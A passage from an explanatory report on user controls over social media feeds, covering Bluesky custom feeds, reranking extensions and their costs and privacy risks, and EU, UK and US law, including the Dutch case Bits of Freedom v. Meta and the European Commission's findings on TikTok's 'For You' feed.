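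It is hard to tell how many people use custom feeds. Popowski and colleagues put the number of feeds in the tens of thousands, some with tens of thousands of users each. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds* advertises 12 million users for the 6,500 feeds built with its service. That is about a quarter of Bluesky's 47 million registered accounts, but Graze doesn't explain whether a "user" reads a feed regularly or opened one once. Far fewer people make their own feeds, and Barua and colleagues describe them as a small fraction of users on platforms that allow it.

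Bluesky has tried to make this easier with Attie, a separate app in which people describe the feed they want to an AI model. It opened by invitation in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* reported a cool reception from Bluesky's existing users. 24matins' *Attie* (2026) reported that by October, Bluesky had extended Attie to making websites, games and quizzes.

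Users can't stop a custom feed's operator from changing its rule, adding sponsored posts or shutting it down. SkyyCast's *The Best Bluesky Custom Feeds Worth Following* (2026) warns that creators often abandon, rename or replace their feeds. Bluesky still decides which posts to remove from its app. A custom feed also contains only what people post to the open network, so it can't help someone whose friends post only on Instagram.

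### Phones, breakages and costs

Most people use social media mainly on phones, where browser extensions don't work in the platforms' apps. On one of the two survey sites Piccardi and colleagues used, 4,293 people started the screening task but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mostly because the others had unsuitable devices or browsers. The other designs avoid this problem, since Facebook saves unfollows to the user's account, so those made on a laptop also apply on a phone, and Bluesky's custom feeds work inside its phone app.

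Extensions also break easily, because they depend on details of a website that the platform can change without notice. In the three-platform experiment, one of the rankers at first worked on x.com but not on twitter.com, and before September a fault kept the team from reliably recording which Facebook posts people viewed. An official channel for outside software is more stable, but only while the platform keeps it open. In 2023, X replaced free access with prices that many developers could not afford, and the tools lost included Block Party, a popular tool for avoiding harassment.

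Reranking also takes time. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, X's feed took about three seconds longer to open. Stray and colleagues limited their server to half a second, but the total delay was still one to two seconds on most platforms. Their software also did not move videos and photos without text, so the method would do little for a feed made up mostly of such posts.

Classifying posts costs money too. Participants in the X experiment viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 32% of them political. If a language model charged a hundredth of a cent per post (an invented price), the monthly cost per person would be:

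Every post: 158 × 30 × $0.0001 ≈ $0.47

Political posts only: 158 × 0.32 × 30 × $0.0001 ≈ $0.15

This cost is trivial for one person, but it is about $28,000 or $9,000 a month for a free tool with 60,000 daily users. Using a cheap first filter and reusing one score for everyone who sees the same post therefore greatly reduce it. Stray estimates that running all of MySky's software independently costs thousands of dollars a month, because it has to process every post on the network. MySky therefore offers other developers access to its system, which spares them the expense but leaves their feeds dependent on MySky.

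Someone also has to pay for repairs to these feeds. Graze lets people who run feeds earn money from advertising and sponsorship, which may keep more feeds running. But this income also gives them the same reason to hold people's attention that the big platforms have. Subscriptions would avoid this but would exclude people who can't pay.

### What outside tools can see

An extension that reranks a feed has to read it, and a feed can reveal a person's politics, health worries and friendships. Piccardi and colleagues recorded which posts people viewed, what they liked and clicked, and how long they stayed. Stray and colleagues collected 196 million items from participants' feeds. The participants had consented, but the people whose posts appeared in those feeds generally had not. Platforms have good reason to worry about this, because in the 2010s a personality quiz gathered data on as many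 as 87 million Facebook users for the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, mostly from friends of the people who took it.

A tool for everyday use needs much less data than an experiment. Barclay's extension sent back only the proportion of accounts a user still followed, unless the user joined the study. A word filter can run entirely on the user's device. Larger language models usually need a server, but the server can delete each post after scoring it. Users mostly have to trust the developer to delete the posts, although published code and independent checks make that easier. An extension can also update itself after installation, so users may later have to trust a new owner if the software is sold.

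Bluesky's design exposes less of users' private information, since the posts and follow lists that feed services use are already public. But a feed's operator can usually still see which accounts open it and when, which is sensitive in itself if the feed is about recovering from an eating disorder.

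## What the law requires of feed controls

A law about feed controls can require that a control exists, that it is easy to find, or that it measurably changes the feed. Most EU, UK and US rules deal with the first two. The most ambitious attempt to enforce the third requirement, an EU case against TikTok, is unfinished.

| Duty | Main rules | Must a control exist? | Must it be easy to find? | Must the feed change? |
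|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the ranking | EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | No | Yes, if the platform offers several options | No |
| Offer an unprofiled feed | EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Yes, on very large platforms | Yes | Profiling must stop, but any subject can still appear |
| Provide content filters | UK Online Safety Act | Yes, on the largest services | Yes | Filters must be designed to work |
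| Make negative feedback work | UK children's codes; EU risk rules | Recommended for children in the UK | The European Commission wants this from TikTok | The European Commission says so, but the case is undecided |
| Restrict minors' personalised feeds | New York and California laws | No | No | Yes, unless a parent consents |
| Do not mislead | EU Digital Services Act, Article 25; US consumer law | No | Hiding a choice can break EU law | Only as far as the company has promised |

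### Explaining the ranking

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 27, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why some matter more than others. Platforms must also describe any options users have for changing the ranking. Small companies are mostly exempt.

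Article 27 doesn't mention numerical weights, so X disclosed more than the article's wording requires when it published its figures. A platform could explain that viewing time and "not interested" presses both affect the feed, and readers still couldn't tell which would have more effect in a particular case.

If a platform has several ways of ranking posts, Article 27 requires it to let users switch between them at any time, using a function that is "directly and easily accessible" from where the ranked posts appear. It does not otherwise require platforms to offer any control.

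### Offering a feed without profiling

Article 38 adds a requirement for very large platforms, which are those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. For each of their recommender systems, they must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Profiling roughly means using software and personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

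The unprofiled option doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's European alternative, for example, shows popular videos. Article 38 therefore guarantees users a different method of choosing posts, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will change how often a subject appears.

The EDPB (2025), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, advises platforms to present the profiled and unprofiled options equally and not to nudge people towards the profiled one. It also says platforms should stop collecting personal data for profiling while the unprofiled option is active. Otherwise, someone who switched back after a month would return to a profile that the platform had kept updating.

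Platforms and campaigners disagree about what counts as easy access. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has complained that YouTube makes its option for a feed without profiling counter-intuitive and hard to reach. A Dutch court has ruled on a similar complaint about Meta.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Facebook and Instagram already had chronological feeds, so the dispute was about whether people could find them and keep them selected. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to Ireland's regulator in April 2025, as Golunova (2025) recounts in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*. When Meta refused to change its apps, Bits of Freedom took the company's Irish subsidiary to the Amsterdam District Court. The group used a fast procedure for provisional orders because a Dutch national election was approaching.

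On 2 October 2025, the court found that Meta had broken the DSA. The chronological option was too hard to reach in several places, including Instagram's home page on Android and Facebook's home page. Meta also switched people back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. The court did not accept that moving between sections was a deliberate choice to return to profiling.

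*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's view that having to choose "again and again" leads to "choice fatigue". Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to switch feeds ten times. The reset would be even harder for people with memory problems, who might not notice that the feed had changed back.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice last and to make it easy to access. The penalty for missing the deadline was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The orders covered only users in the Netherlands.

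Meta said that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should end after the election. Fabbri points out that if the court had accepted both arguments, it would have had nothing to enforce. On 28 October, the day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the orders until the end of December, so voters went through the campaign without the lasting choice that the lower court had considered urgent.

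According to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026), Dutch users can now permanently choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. Meta told the court that it made the changes on 6 January 2026, but that about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March because of technical faults.

Meta appealed but withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, saving them for full proceedings. It mainly argued that the case was no longer urgent. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), because the claims aimed to stop a continuing breach and protect users' freedom to gather information. On 10 March, the court upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new limit after 100 days instead of 50, and further delay would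 add no penalty. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million.

Bits of Freedom argued that many people would not realise that a small "v" beside "For You" on the iPhone app opened a menu containing the other feed. The judges disagreed because they thought the symbol was common enough for users to understand. They cited no user testing, and research on Facebook's settings suggests that people often look for settings in the wrong place.

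The judges also declined to consider Bits of Freedom's complaint that choosing the unprofiled feed removed useful features, because the group had not based a claim on it. It therefore remains unclear how much less useful a platform can legally make the unprofiled feed.

The orders are provisional. Fabbri reports that Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reassess the facts. Meta told Reuters in March that it was confident it complied with the DSA. It has also argued that the Commission, not national courts, should decide the question. As of July 2026, the Commission had not issued an official interpretation of the rule on easy access, so users elsewhere in the EU could not count on the same changes.

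### Content filters for adults in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest services to offer adults features that make them less likely to see certain legal content, or that alert them to it. The duty covers content that promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It also covers abuse and incitement to hatred based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation and disability. It doesn't cover other subjects that people may want to avoid, such as gambling, pregnancy announcements or an ex-partner.

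These features must be easy to access, and services must give registered adults an early chance to keep or change the default settings. The Act doesn't specify the defaults. Ofcom's trials suggest that which default a service chooses could strongly affect how many people end up with a filter.

The Act requires the systems behind each feature to be designed to reduce users' exposure to the content effectively or alert them to it. It doesn't specify how much less of the content users should see, and services have to offer the features only where this is proportionate. A service could meet the duty with warnings, which in experiments generally didn't make distressing material less upsetting to view.

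The duty applies to "Category 1" services, which have a recommender system and more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share posts. It does not take effect until Ofcom publishes a register of these services. Ofcom had not done so by the end of 2025, following a legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

### Making negative feedback work

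Ofcom's children's safety codes, which took effect in the UK in July 2025, cover "not interested" buttons. They recommend that large services with a significant risk of harmful content let children give negative feedback on recommended posts, and use that feedback in later recommendations. A service that only hid the rejected post would not be following this measure. The codes don't specify how much less similar content a child should then see. A company can also meet its legal duty in another way if it can show that its approach works.

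The Commission is applying the DSA's general rules on risk, which cover very large platforms, because the EU has no specific rule about these buttons. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess risks from the design of their services, including harm to mental health. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. Because the measures must be effective, the Commission can examine what a control does to the feed as well as whether it exists.

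The European Commission first questioned TikTok's controls in February 2026. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the app's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss, and its parental controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission said TikTok should also adapt its recommender system, but the findings were mainly about features such as infinite scrolling.

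On 6 November, the European Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's recommendations themselves. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it describes "rabbit holes" in which people who interact with videos on subjects such as sadness or body image receive more and more of them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the Commission's reasoning also has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

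Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that pressing "not interested" may not be enough, because TikTok's system gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials also said refreshing the feed helps only briefly and "not interested" stops working after a while.

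In an independent TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, some rejected topics returned when accounts started watching videos about them again, which fits the claim that viewing can override a refusal. The audit doesn't show that the button's effect fades for someone who keeps pressing it and avoids the videos.

The Commission may have better evidence. Martin reports that the Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and examined about 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and system design. But it keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

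The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be a much bigger change than making a feedback button more effective. Someone who couldn't look away from a diet video would no longer be shown more of them because they watched it. But few people state their preferences, so TikTok would probably rely more on likes, follows and searches, which can also reflect interests people are trying to drop.

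TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). It can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes any decision. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

### Restricting personalised feeds for minors

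Some laws place less responsibility on young users by changing their default feed. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bans "addictive feeds" for under-18s unless a parent consents. It defines these as feeds that choose or order posts using information about the user or their device. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, but they were not final at the end of that year. The ban takes effect 180 days after the rules are final.

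The New York law makes exceptions for posts a user has expressly requested, so a teenager can still follow accounts, search for posts and block particular people. It is less clear how the law would apply to a "not interested" button. A platform that used one press to predict what else the teenager would dislike would be choosing posts based on information about the user. The law might allow controls that remove only what the user specifies, but restrict those that inform predictions. However, the feed would need less correction if the platform had stopped inferring the teenager's interests from their behaviour.

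California passed a similar law, SB 976, in 2024. Until January 2027, its feed restriction applies only when a platform knows that a user is a minor. From then on, platforms must also take reasonable steps to determine users' ages.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The group argues that choosing and ordering posts is a form of expression, like a newspaper editor's choice of stories. The US Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that some feeds are expressive in this way, but it left open whether a feed is expressive if it responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of its own.

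In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states refused to block California's feed restrictions as a whole, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each platform's algorithm works. It did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Individual companies can still argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to their own feeds. The ruling doesn't bind the federal courts that would hear a challenge to New York's law.

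States have also obtained changes through settlements. Alabama sued TikTok in 2025 over harm to young people's mental health, and they settled in September 2026, just before the trial. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) reports that teenagers in the state will get the option of a non-personalised feed. The settlement also includes a two-hour daily limit, a ban on use from midnight to 6 a.m. and stronger parental controls. TikTok could owe up to $183.8 million more if enough other states reach similar settlements.

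Reports differ on what the deal does to the feed. Mallon (2026), in *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal*, describes an end to the customised For You page for Alabama's teenagers. Huamani more specifically describes an option. An option helps only teenagers who find it and want it, whereas ending the personalised page would change the feed for all of them. EU officials said the deal "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

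The Commission has also proposed a law for children, the EU KIDS Act. Martin reports that it would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, and that officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. A platform might comply by adding a few stated preferences to a ranking that still depended mostly on behaviour. The European Parliament and member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

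Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires platforms accessible to minors to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on this duty include adapting recommender systems to reduce children's exposure to harmful content, according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026).

### Controls that do not do what they say

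The US has no general federal law requiring feed controls, but companies can face legal action for misdescribing the ones they offer. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. Under the federal test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

What the law requires a control to do depends largely on its label. A "show fewer posts like this" button that cut similar posts by 11% might disappoint users, but its label would be literally true. Continued recommendations from a channel would be harder to defend after a user chose "Don't recommend channel", because that label implies that they will stop. TikTok's statement that a refresh makes a user's feed look "as if they just signed up" is even more specific.

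New York alleges that TikTok gave some users a reset that did nothing. If the state proves this, it would be a much clearer case of deception than a button that has only a weak effect. Alabama's claims were broader. Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal* reports that the state's settlement with TikTok resolved allegations that the company had harmed children and misled users about safety. Because the case ended before trial, it set no precedent on how well a feed control has to work.

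In the EU, Article 25 of the DSA bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Amsterdam District Court applied this ban to Meta's practice of undoing people's choice of feed, even though the chronological option worked while it was on, so the ban covers more than false labels. Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, so some complaints about misleading controls fall under those laws instead.

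Deception law may not lead to better controls, because a company can comply by promising less. It could rename "Don't recommend channel" as "Recommend this channel less", or remove the button, without changing how it ranks posts.
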